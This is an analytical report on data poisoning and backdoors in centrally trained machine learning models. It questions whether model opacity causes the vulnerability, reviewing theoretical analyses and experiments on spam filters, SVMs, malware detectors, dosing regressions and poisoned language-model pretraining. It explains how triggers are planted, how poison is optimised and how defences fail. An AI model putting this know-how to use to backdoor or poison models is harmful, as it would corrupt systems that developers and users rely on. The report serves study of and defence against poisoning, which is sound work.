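# Data Poisoning of Centrally Trained Machine Learning Models and the Role of Model Opacity

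## What data poisoning is and what model opacity could mean

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine learning model's training data to change what the trained model does. The model may be a classifier that sorts files into harmless and malicious, or a large language model that writes text and code. Both learn their behaviour from examples, so anyone who can alter the examples has some influence over that behaviour. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, dates the first known attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008.

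Most of today's prominent models are neural networks, and a large neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers that no person can read the way an engineer reads source code. Some poisoning attacks may work because nobody can see what the model has learned, while others may work for different reasons. This explanation is hard to test as stated, because "nobody can see" covers several quite different situations.

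### How training turns examples into behaviour

Take a program that reads restaurant reviews and labels each one positive or negative. Its developer collects n reviews. Each has a text x and a label y. The program is a function f with adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, and a loss function ℓ measures how far the program's output on a review lies from that review's label. Training is a search for the parameters that make the average loss small:

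L(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)]

Training adjusts a neural network's parameters in small steps. The training program takes a batch of examples, uses the gradient to find the direction of change that would lower the loss fastest, moves the parameters slightly in that direction, and repeats. Language models learn the same way, but in the first and longest stage the "label" is the next fragment of the text, so nobody has to write labels.

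Now let an outsider add examples that make up a share ε of the final training set. The quantity to minimise becomes

(1 − ε) · L_clean(θ) + ε · L_poison(θ)

Training will tend to find a setting of the parameters that lowers both terms, if one exists, because nothing in this formula marks the second term as hostile. The share ε is the poison fraction, and the number of corrupted examples is the poison count. The distinction matters as data sets grow, because a hundred corrupted examples are 1% of ten thousand but 0.0001% of a hundred million.

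### What poisoning can aim at

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy. For example, if someone swaps the labels on a large batch of reviews, so that praise is labeled as complaint, the developer's model does badly on nearly everything.

Targeted poisoning changes a model's output only on inputs the attacker chooses. Suppose a restaurant owner wants the program to classify one scathing newspaper review as positive. The owner adds similar reviews, labeled positive, to the training data, and the program still classifies other reviews about as accurately as before.

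A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, the trigger. The owner might plant reviews that mention "seven green umbrellas", all labelled positive. The trained model then labels any review containing that phrase positive, however damning, and classifies other reviews normally. In an image classifier, the trigger is often a small patch of pixels. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour appears.

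The distinction between targeted poisoning and backdoors is less clear in language models. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that makes a model answer badly whenever the question contains a particular trigger word. They classify it as targeted poisoning, but it is a backdoor by the definition just given.

Other attacks target the finished model rather than its training. In evasion, the attacker alters an input, for instance by adding faint noise to a photograph, so that a soundly trained model makes an error on it. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a document that a language model will read. An attacker with access to the stored parameters can also overwrite them. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, treat such tampering as a separate "model attack", whereas Vassilev and colleagues classify it as "model poisoning".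 Defending against evasion requires hardening the model or screening its inputs, because an audit of the training set will not reveal the attack. Backdoor attacks involve both training and the finished model, because the attacker must first corrupt the training data and later get the trigger into an input.

### What an attacker may control

The weakest attacker controls some of the data and nothing else. Studies usually limit that share to under 30% of the samples, according to *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021). This limit is generous for an attack on a small laboratory data set and completely unrealistic for one on the text of the web.

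An attacker who also controls the labels can flip them without changing any reviews. Without that control, the attacker has to mount a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned example carries a label that looks correct to a human checker. The umbrella phrase would work this way if the owner placed it only in reviews that really were favourable. Vassilev and colleagues give malware detection as a realistic case, where anyone can submit a file to a shared threat-intelligence service but antivirus engines assign its label.

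Some attackers gain access to the training code and may alter a third-party library or the random number generator used in training. The extreme case is outsourced training, where a customer with little computing power gives a data set to an untrusted company and gets a model back. Cinà and colleagues point out that this customer never learns which data the company used and can only measure the model's accuracy on held-out examples. A backdoored model can pass that check because the customer's examples do not contain the trigger.

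The last power is to send updates directly to a server that combines the work of many participants, which is possible only in some training setups.

### One trainer, many suppliers

In central training, one party gathers the data and runs the whole training process. That party picks the sources, writes the filters, chooses the loss function and keeps the data set, so in principle it can inspect any example. But it usually doesn't write the data itself. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a language model with 520 billion parameters might need 11 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of training text, and developers scrape text on that scale from the public web. Some widely shared data sets are only lists of labels and links to other people's servers, so an attacker may be able to buy one of the listed domains and change the content there. In later stages of training, developers often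 pay large numbers of people to write model answers or rank them. Thousands of people a company has never met can therefore determine what data its model learns from, even when the company controls the whole training process.

Federated learning divides training among many participants, who keep their raw data on their own machines and send only model updates to a server. This makes the method attractive where privacy matters. In a typical round, the server sends out the current model, each participant trains it on local data and returns the change in the parameters, and the server combines the changes, often by averaging them, into the next version. A participant may poison its local data, as an outsider would poison a web page. It may also skip the training and send an arbitrary update. Researchers call a participant that does this Byzantine, and they have designed rules for combining updates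 that limit what a few such participants can do.

Centrally trained models can still be trained on untrusted data. A person who poisons a web page can only contribute examples, and the developer's training process determines how those examples change the parameters, whereas a Byzantine participant in federated learning submits parameter changes directly. The central trainer can also read the examples, which a federated server is designed not to see.

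### The claim that opacity is to blame

Ramirez and colleagues come close to claiming that opaque models are easier to poison. They argue that neural networks have a major flaw in interpretability, the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches a prediction, and that "Low interpretability leads to vulnerabilities related to privacy issues". But that sentence is about privacy, and their survey includes no test of it and no citation for it. They also urge developers to stop treating models as black boxes, arguing that finding security flaws requires a deep understanding of the model. This is more relevant to poisoning, but it is also an opinion, and it concerns what defenders need rather than whether opacity makes a model easier to poison.

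But Ramirez and colleagues also write in the survey that attackers could use any gain in interpretability to craft more effective poison. Vassilev and colleagues describe one such case, in which Severi and colleagues used explainability techniques (methods for working out which features of an input drive a model's decision) to build clean-label poison with small triggers against several kinds of malware classifier.

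In its discussion of defences, the survey describes another form of opacity: collaborative learning is especially vulnerable to poisoning because the server cannot inspect the process that produces the updates. This does not depend on whether anyone can interpret a neural network, since a server receiving updates to a ten-line decision tree could not inspect that process either.

This report distinguishes three senses of opacity. The first, illegibility, means that people cannot tell from a model's parameters what it has learned. Even when the parameters are public, a researcher may be unable to tell whether they contain a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit an open model's parameters for vulnerabilities in the way they can often audit open-source software.

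Secrecy means that someone withholds the model, or the details of its training, from someone else. Customers and outside auditors cannot check details that are withheld from them, but withholding those details from an attacker, if anything, helps protect the model. Ramirez and colleagues report that one attack on image data, TensorClog, loses most of its effect when the attacker does not know details such as the target's architecture and starting weights. But Cinà and colleagues describe the standard workaround, in which the attacker collects similar data, trains a surrogate model, crafts the poison against the surrogate and uses it on the real target. They say such attacks transfer to the target with high probability under fairly mild conditions.

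Opacity can also mean unseen data, where the trainer has not examined, or is not allowed to examine, the training data. Scraped text is hard to examine because of its volume, and Zhao and colleagues call it impractical to inspect every sample. In federated learning, the design prevents the trainer from seeing the data. Unseen data is easy to confuse with secrecy. Vassilev and colleagues, citing an index from May 2024, observe that few developers of large models publish key details about their data sources. This is secrecy towards the public, and the developers themselves may or may not know their data well.

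A model can be opaque in one sense but not in another. For example, a neural network is illegible even when its weights and data set are published, while a bank's short list of lending rules is easy to read but may be secret. If several hospitals fit a simple linear model together without showing each other their records, the model is legible, but no single party has seen all the data behind it.

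### What opacity might do, and how one could tell

Opacity might let the attack succeed in the first place. There is reason to doubt this of illegibility even before any experiment, because training the same type of model with the same data and code produces the same parameters whether or not an expert can read them afterwards. If illegibility contributes to success, then, it must be because readable types of model respond differently to poison. This could be tested by adding the same poison, at the same fraction, to the training data of readable and unreadable models of similar accuracy. The claim would gain support if the readable models resisted the attack. It would lose support if they were just as vulnerable, or if the damage could be proved from the loss function and the poison fraction without any assumption about readability.

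Model capacity can confound such comparisons. Zhao and colleagues note that deep networks have the capacity to memorise poisoned samples without doing noticeably worse on clean ones. Large networks tend to have both high capacity and low legibility, so if small readable models resist backdoors, it might only be because they lack the capacity to store them.

To test the effect of secrecy, researchers can run the same attack twice, once with knowledge of the target model and once without. If the attack succeeds less often without that knowledge, secrecy towards attackers protects the model, contrary to the claim that opacity makes it more vulnerable. To test the effect of unseen training data, they can have a defender check the examples. If the attack then fails, the lack of checking was part of the cause. Clean-label poisoning is a hard case for this second test because a checker may read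 every example and approve it.

A second possibility is that opacity hides the result of poisoning. This is unlikely for indiscriminate poisoning, which Vassilev and colleagues say usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. It is much more plausible for targeted poisoning and backdoors, which barely change those figures. Zhao and colleagues assert that the nonlinearity and high dimensionality of deep networks make the effects of poisoning hard to assess, though this is again a survey's judgement, unsupported by a measurement. Better evidence would be a finding that inspectors with all the parameters still cannot tell poisoned models from clean ones, or a proof that no practical inspection could do so. Evidence against the claim would include detectors that reliably find backdoors, with few false alarms, in models whose makers tried to evade them, or a backdoor that went unnoticed in a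 readable model, for example as one plausible-looking rule among several thousand.

Finally, opacity might hinder repair once someone knows that a model is poisoned. Repair can mean removing particular parameters, training further on clean data, or retraining from scratch without the bad examples. Vassilev and colleagues also describe poison forensics, which traces a deployed model's misbehaviour back to the training samples responsible. Opacity would be the obstacle if repairs guided by an understanding of the parameters succeeded where repairs made without it failed. If retraining on a cleaned data set removes the behaviour, the trainer does not need to understand the parameters, and repair mostly requires computing power. If the trainer cannot find the bad examples because it kept no record of its sources, or because the examples are stored on other people's phones, the obstacle is unseen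 data, and even a perfectly readable model would not give the trainer a clean data set to start from.

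## Mathematical analyses of why a little bad data can be enough

If 1,000 measurements average 0, adding one false value of 10,010 raises the average to 10, because the 1,001 values now total 10,010. Whoever supplied the false value could have moved the average to any number by choosing a different value. The median moves only from the midpoint of the two central measurements to the upper of the two, and a false value of ten billion would have moved it no further.

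The mean and the median are both fitted models with a single parameter θ. The mean is the θ that minimises the average of ½(x − θ)². The gradient for one value x is θ − x, so each value pulls on the mean in proportion to its distance. The median minimises the average of |x − θ|, where the gradient is +1 or −1 at any distance, so every value pulls equally hard. Anyone can read either number, but the mean is fragile and the median is robust, entirely because of their loss functions.

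### How far poison moves a fitted model

Similar reasoning works, approximately, for models with many parameters. Let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise the mixed loss (1 − ε) · L_clean + ε · L_poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, prove that for a small poison fraction ε

θ(ε) − θ(0) ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g

Here θ(0) is the result of training on clean data alone, and g is the average gradient of the loss on the poisoned examples, measured at θ(0). H is the Hessian of the clean loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how sharply that loss curves upwards in each direction around θ(0). H⁻¹ is the inverse of H.

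The formula comes from finding the point where the gradients from the poison and the clean data cancel. At θ(0) the gradient of the clean loss is zero, so at first only the poison moves the parameters, with a gradient of about εg. As the parameters move, the clean loss develops an opposing gradient of about H times the distance moved, and the movement stops when the two cancel. In the example of the mean, H is 1, g is −10,010 and ε is 1/1,001, which gives a shift of exactly 10. With more parameters, the inverse of H means that the same poison gradient moves the model a short way in directions where the clean loss rises steeply and a long way where it is nearly flat.

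The clean loss rises much more slowly. Its slope at θ(0) is zero, so for small shifts in the parameters, the rise is roughly proportional to the square of the shift. Halder and colleagues give the rise as (ε²/2) · gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g, where G is the Hessian of the loss on clean test data. If an attacker uses a tenth of the poison, the shift falls to a tenth and the rise in clean loss to a hundredth. But the model's output on one chosen input generally changes in proportion to the shift, so as the amount of poison falls, the effect the attacker wants shrinks more slowly than the damage a developer could measure.

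The proof requires smooth losses, a small ε and a clean optimum around which the loss curves upwards in every direction. It does not depend on whether anyone can interpret θ. An ordinary linear regression with a dozen named coefficients is more likely to meet the proof's conditions than a large neural network, which usually has many directions in which the loss is almost flat.

### Clean damage in language models

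Halder and colleagues also measured how performance on clean text falls as the poison fraction grows. They trained language models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, built like the open OLMo models, on web text. They inserted conversations into this text in which the user's message was a single rare character repeated ten times. The assistant replied with random bytes in one version and with French translations of English documents in another. For each poisoned model, they trained a matching model without the poison, using the same architecture, number of tokens and training schedule. They then measured the poisoned model's relative rise Δ in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) over the matching model on clean text.

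The results fitted a power law, Δ ≈ C · ε^a, where a was not a whole number. Both C and a drifted during training and changed with model size. The assumptions behind the calculation above allow only whole powers of ε, normally starting with ε², so at least one of them must fail for these models.

Halder and colleagues attribute this to training stopping before it has finished. A direction in which the loss has curvature λ takes roughly 1/λ time to learn, so a run of length T leaves the flattest directions largely untrained. They assume that the flat directions follow a heavy-tailed distribution, so a longer run always reaches more of them. The clean error that training could still remove then shrinks as T^(−β), while the displacement caused by the poison grows as T^γ. Where the two effects balance, clean damage scales as ε^a with a = 2β/(β + γ). As β becomes very large, a approaches 2, which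 recovers the quadratic rule.

If training stops before the model reaches the optimum for clean test data, the clean loss still has a non-zero slope, so the poison can also raise that loss in direct proportion to ε. Halder and colleagues argue that this linear effect dominates in their smaller models.

The evidence for the explanation is thinner than the evidence for the power law. The researchers measured the distribution of curvatures in only one model, with 168 million parameters, and assumed that the training runs were about as long as the balance point requires. They call the link to language models a modelling hypothesis. They estimated the exponent of the heavy tail in that model at about 0.33, which gives a value of roughly 1.14 for a in the simplest version of their formula. If that is right, using 100 times less poison would reduce clean damage about 190-fold, rather than 10,000-fold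 as under the quadratic rule, and light poisoning would be easier to notice than the rule implies. They did not measure whether the trigger worked, and they used larger poison fractions than backdoor studies usually do.

The paper's exact solution is for a linear regression, a model any statistician could read. Each training example carries information about just one of many coefficients, the data have heavy tails, and the trainer clips extreme values at the best level for the given amount of poison, ε. When the number of coefficients grows in proportion to the number of examples, each coefficient is estimated from only a few clean examples, and a single poisoned one can overwhelm them. When every coefficient has plenty of clean examples, they dilute the poison. For one setting of the tail, the extra error scales as ε^(1/2) when clean examples are sparse, so 100 times less poison reduces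 the error only 10-fold. With plentiful clean examples it scales as ε, and the same cut in poison reduces it 100-fold. Simulations matched both exponents.

### A backdoor in a readable linear model

In the extreme case of sparsity, the clean data contain no information about one of the model's weights. Suppose the restaurant-review program is a linear model that adds up a weight for each word or phrase and classifies a review as positive if the total is above zero. One of its features is the phrase "seven green umbrellas", which no clean review contains, so its value is zero throughout the clean data. An attacker adds m reviews in which this feature has size a.

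Say the other words give each of these reviews a score of −1, while the attacker's label calls for +1. The needed shift r is then 2. Keep the other weights fixed, which is nearly what happens when clean data are plentiful. Training by squared error, with a penalty λ on the square of the trigger's weight v, chooses v to minimise

m(r − av)² + λv²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

v = mar / (ma² + λ)

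The number of clean reviews does not appear in the formula because each clean review multiplies v by zero and therefore cannot lower v. Without a penalty, the formula reduces to v = r/a for any m, so one poisoned review is enough.

For example, if m = 250, a = 1, r = 2 and λ = 10 (illustrative values, not experimental ones), the weight is 500/260, or about 1.92. This raises a triggered review's score from −1 to 0.92, which makes it positive. The weight is the same whether the developer has ten thousand reviews or a hundred million.

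Many training programs add the penalty to the average loss rather than the sum. This is equivalent to using the summed loss with a penalty of nλ instead of λ, where n is the number of training examples. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by n then replaces the poison count m with the poison fraction m/n. The last column of the table uses a penalty of 0.001 per example, which equals the fixed penalty at n = 10,000.

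| Training examples | Poison fraction | Trigger weight, fixed penalty | Trigger weight, growing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 1.92 | 0.40 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00025% | 1.92 | 0.005 |

The model's score for a triggered review changes sign when ma² is larger than the penalty. With a fixed penalty, 11 poisoned reviews would be enough. With a penalty that grows with the data set, 250 poisoned reviews stop working once the data set reaches 250,000 reviews. Whether the number of poisoned reviews or their fraction matters therefore depends on how the training code sets the penalty, which has nothing to do with the attacker.

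Clean examples can also make the poisoned fraction matter again. If c honest reviews contain the phrase and the other words already score them correctly, those reviews push the phrase's weight toward zero, and the formula becomes v = mar / ((m + c)a² + λ). With c = 1,000, the weight drops to 0.40 even under the fixed penalty. As the data set grows, c grows too if honest reviewers use the phrase at a steady rate, but it stays at zero if they never use it. The arithmetic would be the same for a rare phrase that honest reviewers do use as praise, which suggests that there are limits to telling poison from natural features.

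This backdoor exists in a model where each weight belongs to a named feature, so an attack can succeed even when the model is legible. Legibility might still help someone find the backdoor. An inspector who looked up the phrase would see that it has a weight of 1.92 even though no trusted review contains it, but in a model with a million features, the inspector would need some reason to look up that phrase.

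### Spare capacity

The linear model was vulnerable because it had a weight that was not needed to classify the clean data. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) measures this kind of slack with a quantity called memorization capacity, which is defined using groups of inputs that never occur in clean data. It is the largest number of such groups for which, whatever label is assigned to each group, the training procedure could choose a classifier that gives those labels and still classifies clean data correctly.

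They then prove that a backdoor attack exists if the capacity, counting only groups that consist of triggered inputs, is at least one, and that no attack meets their definition of success if it is zero. The number of poisoned examples that suffices depends on the attack success rate the attacker wants and on the VC dimension of the set of classifiers, a standard measure of its richness. It does not depend on the amount of clean data, so the poison fraction can be arbitrarily small.

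Whether a linear classifier can be backdoored depends on the clean data. If there are d features but the clean data vary in only s independent directions, the capacity is at least d − s. With 1,000 features and 900 directions, an attacker could plant 100 backdoors at once. With enough spare dimensions, a random direction will probably work as a trigger, so the attacker does not need to know what the clean data look like. But if the clean data fill the whole region of possible inputs, and the region's shape meets certain conditions, the capacity is zero and the backdoor is impossible. A classifier that can be backdoored and one that cannot may have the same number of weights and be equally easy to read.

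Another of their examples is a classifier that sorts numbers between 0 and 1 by a list of cut-points where the label switches. If the task needs one switch and the trainer allows nine, eight are spare. Two spare switches are enough to relabel an isolated point, so the capacity is at least four. The classifier has this capacity even though a list of nine cut-points is easy to read.

Under Manoj and Blum's definition, memorization capacity depends on which functions the trainer can choose, not on how those functions are written down. Rewriting a linear classifier as code that nobody could follow would not change its memorization capacity, and neither would printing every weight with a helpful name.

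These results rest on strict assumptions: there are two labels, some available classifier is perfect on clean data, the trainer finds a classifier that fits the whole training set without error, and the poisoned examples carry wrong labels. The impossibility result therefore rules out only a backdoor that can be fit without error alongside any amount of clean data, and an attacker might be satisfied with a weaker one.

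Manoj and Blum also study defenses. If a trainer limits the size of the weights and requires a margin (a minimum distance between the examples and the decision boundary) larger than the triggers, the classifier cannot fit a sufficiently poisoned data set perfectly, so a failure to fit is a sign of poisoning. More generally, a trainer who knows the set of possible triggers can train the classifier to give the right label under all of them. With enough data, the trainer either gets a classifier without a backdoor or sees the fit fail and can reject the data set. In a small trial on handwritten digits, the loss under this kind of training rose with the poison fraction. Manoj and Blum also prove that, under similar assumptions, learning a robust classifier is about as hard as filtering the poison out of the training set. These methods require access to the data and a good guess about the triggers,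 but they don't require interpreting the parameters, so of the three kinds of opacity, unseen data would be the obstacle.

### Trigger strength and learned features

The analyses so far have treated the trigger's size as fixed, but an attacker who makes the trigger more conspicuous may need fewer poisoned examples. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculate this tradeoff for a model small enough to solve exactly.

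Their clean data form two classes, each a Gaussian cloud, with the same spread and opposite centres. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, adds a trigger of strength α in a fixed direction, and changes the labels to the other class. The model is a single artificial neuron,

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

where the vector w holds ordinary linear weights, u is a direction that the neuron can single out as a feature, β is the strength of its response to that feature, and c is a constant. Seddik and Seddik compare two versions. In the first β is zero, which leaves a linear classifier and stands for a network whose internal features do not change during training. In the second, u points along the trigger as far as possible, and training sets the remaining numbers. This stands for a network that learns features from the data, including the poisoned data.

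In the linear version, the poison shifts the weights by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered input is displaced by α in the same direction, so its score changes in proportion to πα². To keep that effect constant with less poison, the attacker has to raise the trigger strength α in proportion to π^(−1/2). In the feature-learning version, the poison gives the squared term a nonzero coefficient β proportional to πα². The squared term responds to a triggered input in proportion to α², so the total effect is proportional to πα⁴ and the required trigger strength grows only as π^(−1/4). With 100 times less poison, the linear model needs a trigger 10 times stronger, and the feature learner needs one about 3.2 times stronger. In both versions, clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π².

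The fraction of poisoned examples matters here, though only their count mattered in the umbrella example, because the Gaussian clouds spread out in every direction, including the trigger's. Every clean example therefore counteracts a weight in that direction, just as the honest reviews containing the phrase did. The linear version follows the same formula, with the spread of the clean data in place of the penalty. Seddik and Seddik's analysis also shows how narrow Manoj and Blum's impossibility result is. It accepts some errors, and with a strong enough trigger the backdoor succeeds most of the time even though the clean data leave no direction empty.

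These exponents assume that the clouds are Gaussian, that the trigger direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes, and that training minimises the squared error exactly over unlimited data. The power laws hold in the limit of rare poison. The largest idealisation is that u already points along the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik learned u by gradient descent, the overlap reached between 0.6 and 0.95 of its maximum. They show that partial overlap is enough for the law more favourable to the attacker to hold once the poison is rare enough.

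Their tests on three image collections are less independent of the theory than they sound, because the main comparison used artificial points sampled from a Gaussian with the estimated centre and spread of two classes of images. The fitted slopes were close to −1/2 and −1/4. At a poison fraction of 1% and a trigger strength of 1, the attack success rate for the version based on handwritten digits was 97% with feature learning and 15% without. They also trained an actual network with its features either frozen or free to change, and the attack needed a weaker trigger when the features were free, at every poison fraction they tried.

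The result only partly explains the near-constant poison count reported in language models, although Seddik and Seddik present it as a mechanism for that finding. If the count stays constant while the data set grows 100-fold, the poisoned fraction falls 100-fold, and under their law the trigger must then be about 3.2 times stronger. If the trigger's strength is fixed, the attacker must still poison a fixed fraction of the data rather than a fixed number of examples.

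Feature learning is different from illegibility, although large neural networks have both. This neuron can be fully inspected, and the effect of the poison is visible because training on clean data gives a β of exactly zero. Opacity matters to their argument only in auditing. An auditor who cannot examine the learned direction has to assume that the attack that needs less poison is available. This affects how an outsider should estimate the risk, but the attack would work equally well if every number in the neuron were public.

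### When stronger triggers backfire

In that model, a stronger trigger always helps the attacker, up to a ceiling, because the same trigger appears in training and in use. In practice, the trigger in use is often more limited than the one in training. A sticker on a road sign can only be so large, but an attacker who edits training images can make the mark as bold as they like. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) keep the trigger in use fixed and vary only the one in training. They find that as the training trigger gets stronger, the attack success rate rises to a peak and then declines.

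In the umbrella formula, with 250 poisoned reviews and a fixed penalty of 10, the weight is 1.92 for a training trigger of size 1, 0.99 for size 2, and 0.40 for size 5. A large trigger lets the model fit the poisoned reviews with a small weight, which then has little effect on a triggered review of size 1. The weight peaks at 5, when the trigger size is a = √(λ/m), or 0.2 here. For squared loss, Flynn and colleagues obtain an expression of the same form, with α in the numerator and a constant plus a multiple of α² in the denominator. Their training objective averages the loss over the examples and adds a fixed penalty, so their expression depends on the fraction of examples that are poisoned.

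Their analysis covers a family of linear classifiers that includes logistic regression. It assumes Gaussian data, a trigger direction unrelated to the difference between the classes, and a number of features that grows in proportion to the number of examples. This last, high-dimensional assumption matters for their second finding, that clean accuracy rises as the training trigger gets stronger. A stronger trigger makes the poison easier to fit, so it interferes less with the weights that the model uses on clean inputs. This would not change accuracy if data were unlimited, but limited data leaves random error in the learned weights, and a stronger clean signal is less affected by that error. For a pair of classes from the CIFAR-10 image collection, they attribute about 20% of the variance in the classifier's score to such error.

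They tested the theory with logistic regression on those images, and the results matched closely. They then trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the same two classes with 5% poison and a two-by-two-pixel trigger in a corner. Averaged over 25 runs, clean accuracy again rose with the training trigger, and attack success again peaked and then fell. The proofs do not cover ResNet-18, and they do not depend on the model being illegible. Logistic regression, which has one coefficient per pixel value that anyone can inspect, shows the same peak as ResNet-18, whose parameters nobody can read.

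A trigger does the most damage in the direction in which clean data vary least, because few clean examples counteract a weight there. Seddik and Seddik write the opposite, that a trigger needs less strength along a direction of large variance, but in their formula the required strength falls as the variance in the trigger's direction falls. The limiting case is a phrase that appears in no clean review, which has zero variance in the clean data.

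## Experiments on readable models and on image classifiers

The calculations above show that an attacker can poison a readable model in principle. Researchers have also done it in experiments on a spam filter, a detector of malicious PDF files and a model that predicts drug doses. Several of these attacks predate the first well-known backdoor in a neural network, which dates from 2017.

### A spam filter built from word counts

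SpamBayes is an open-source spam filter that learns one score for each word. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked it at a time when it had more than 700,000 downloads. The filter computes the raw score of a word w as

P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word w. A score near 1 means the word occurs mostly in spam. The filter moves the scores of rarely seen words towards a default value, then combines up to 150 of the most informative scores to classify the message as spam, legitimate or unsure. Anyone can print the table of scores and read it.

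In the simplest attack, the attacker sends emails that each contain an entire dictionary. These emails are unwanted, so they enter the training set correctly labeled as spam and raise the spam scores of the words in them. How much a word's score rises depends on how often the word already appears in legitimate mail. Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and three words are each ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. The table shows their raw scores before and after 101 attack emails arrive.

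| Legitimate messages with the word | Spam messages with the word | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The filter ignores scores between 0.4 and 0.6, so the word in the middle row stops counting as evidence that a message is legitimate. The rare word now counts heavily against any message that contains it. As with the umbrella phrase, rare features are less protected from poisoning because fewer honest examples contain them.

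The training set held 10,000 messages. When about 1% of the training mail was attack emails built from 90,000 words common in Usenet discussions, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the emails were extremely long. At 2% of the messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the clean mail together. Nelson and colleagues set aside the possibility that a user might look through the training mail, but a user who did would probably have noticed the attack. The attack therefore depended on no one looking at the data, but not on anything being hard to read.

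A second attack targeted a single future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sent 300 emails to an inbox of 5,000 messages, using words the bid was likely to contain. Guessing 30% of the words was enough to change the filter's classification of 60% of the 20 target messages. The researchers also tried a defence that trains the filter with and without each email and rejects the harmful ones. It caught every dictionary email but could not distinguish the second attack's emails from ordinary spam. The printed table of scores contains evidence of that attack, but a reader would have to know in advance which supplier's name should not look like spam.

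### The attacker's two-level problem

The dictionary attack needs almost no calculation, because a SpamBayes word score does not depend on the other words in a message. In most models the parameters interact, so the attacker has to predict how the learner will respond to the poison. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, write this as one optimisation inside another:

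choose D_p to maximise W(D′, θ*)

where θ* minimises L(D_train ∪ D_p, θ)

The first line is the attacker's choice of poison D_p, and the second is ordinary training on the clean data D_train plus D_p. W measures the damage to the trained model on a set of clean examples D′. This set is a sample of typical inputs for indiscriminate poisoning, but contains only the inputs the attacker cares about for targeted poisoning.

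The best size for the umbrella trigger, √(λ/m), is the solution to a small problem of this kind, because it accounts for the weight the learner would choose in response.

Larger models rarely allow such a neat answer, so the attacker improves a poisoned example in small steps. Each step requires knowing how the trained parameters would move if the example x_c moved slightly. At the end of training the gradient of the loss is zero, and it must still be zero after the example moves and the model retrains. This condition gives

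∂θ*/∂x_c = −(1/N) · H⁻¹ · ∂g_c/∂x_c

where g_c is the gradient of the loss on the poisoned example, N is the number of training examples and H is the Hessian of the training loss. It is the same balance between poison and clean data that determined how far a small poison fraction shifts a model. The attacker moves x_c in the direction that does most damage, retrains, and repeats.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used this method on a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. The classifier distinguished pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, using one weight per pixel. They took an image of one digit, gave it the other digit's label and adjusted its pixels step by step. In their example runs, adding this single image to 100 clean ones raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Changing the label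 alone raised the error much less.

A person can display this classifier's 784 weights as a picture, so illegibility can't explain the result. The tiny training set helps explain it, because one image was about 1% of the data. The attacker also knew every training image, which Biggio and colleagues call a generally unrealistic assumption. The results varied a lot between runs, which they attribute to the small samples.

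### Linear models for malware and medicine

Readable models can also mislead the people who read them. *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) describes attacks on linear detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors count how often each of 114 keywords occurs in a file's structure and give each keyword a weight. The paper compares three penalties on large weights. LASSO penalises the sum of their absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero and leaves a short list of keywords. Ridge regression penalises their squares and tends to keep many keywords with small weights. Elastic net combines both penalties. An analyst trying to understand a detector would prefer the short list, and the paper mentions easier interpretation as a reason to select features.

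They trained each detector on 300 files and added up to 75 crafted ones, a poison fraction of 20%. At that level the LASSO detector's error rose from 2% to 20%, and the other two did slightly better. The keyword lists changed substantially at much lower poison fractions. With less than 5% poison, LASSO's choice of keywords matched its original choice about as well as a random selection would, which means about eight in common for a list of 30 keywords out of 114. An analyst reading the poisoned model would find a short, clear list that the attacker had largely determined.

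Ridge regression was the most robust of the three detectors, though its advantage in error was small. If opacity made models easier to poison, the detector with the shortest list of features should have been the most robust. Xiao and colleagues suggest that ridge spreads its weight over many features, so each training example has less influence on which features rank highest.

Jagielski and colleagues attacked linear regression, which predicts a number rather than a class. One of their data sets records patients who took warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and the model predicts each patient's dose from demographic, genetic and medical details. The attacker could choose both the details and the dose of each invented patient, within the range of the real data. When invented patients made up 20% of the data, the median change in the predicted dose was 139% for LASSO and 151% for ridge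 regression. That is a lot of data for an attacker to control, but at 8% they still report a change of 75% for half of the patients, none of whom actually received these doses.

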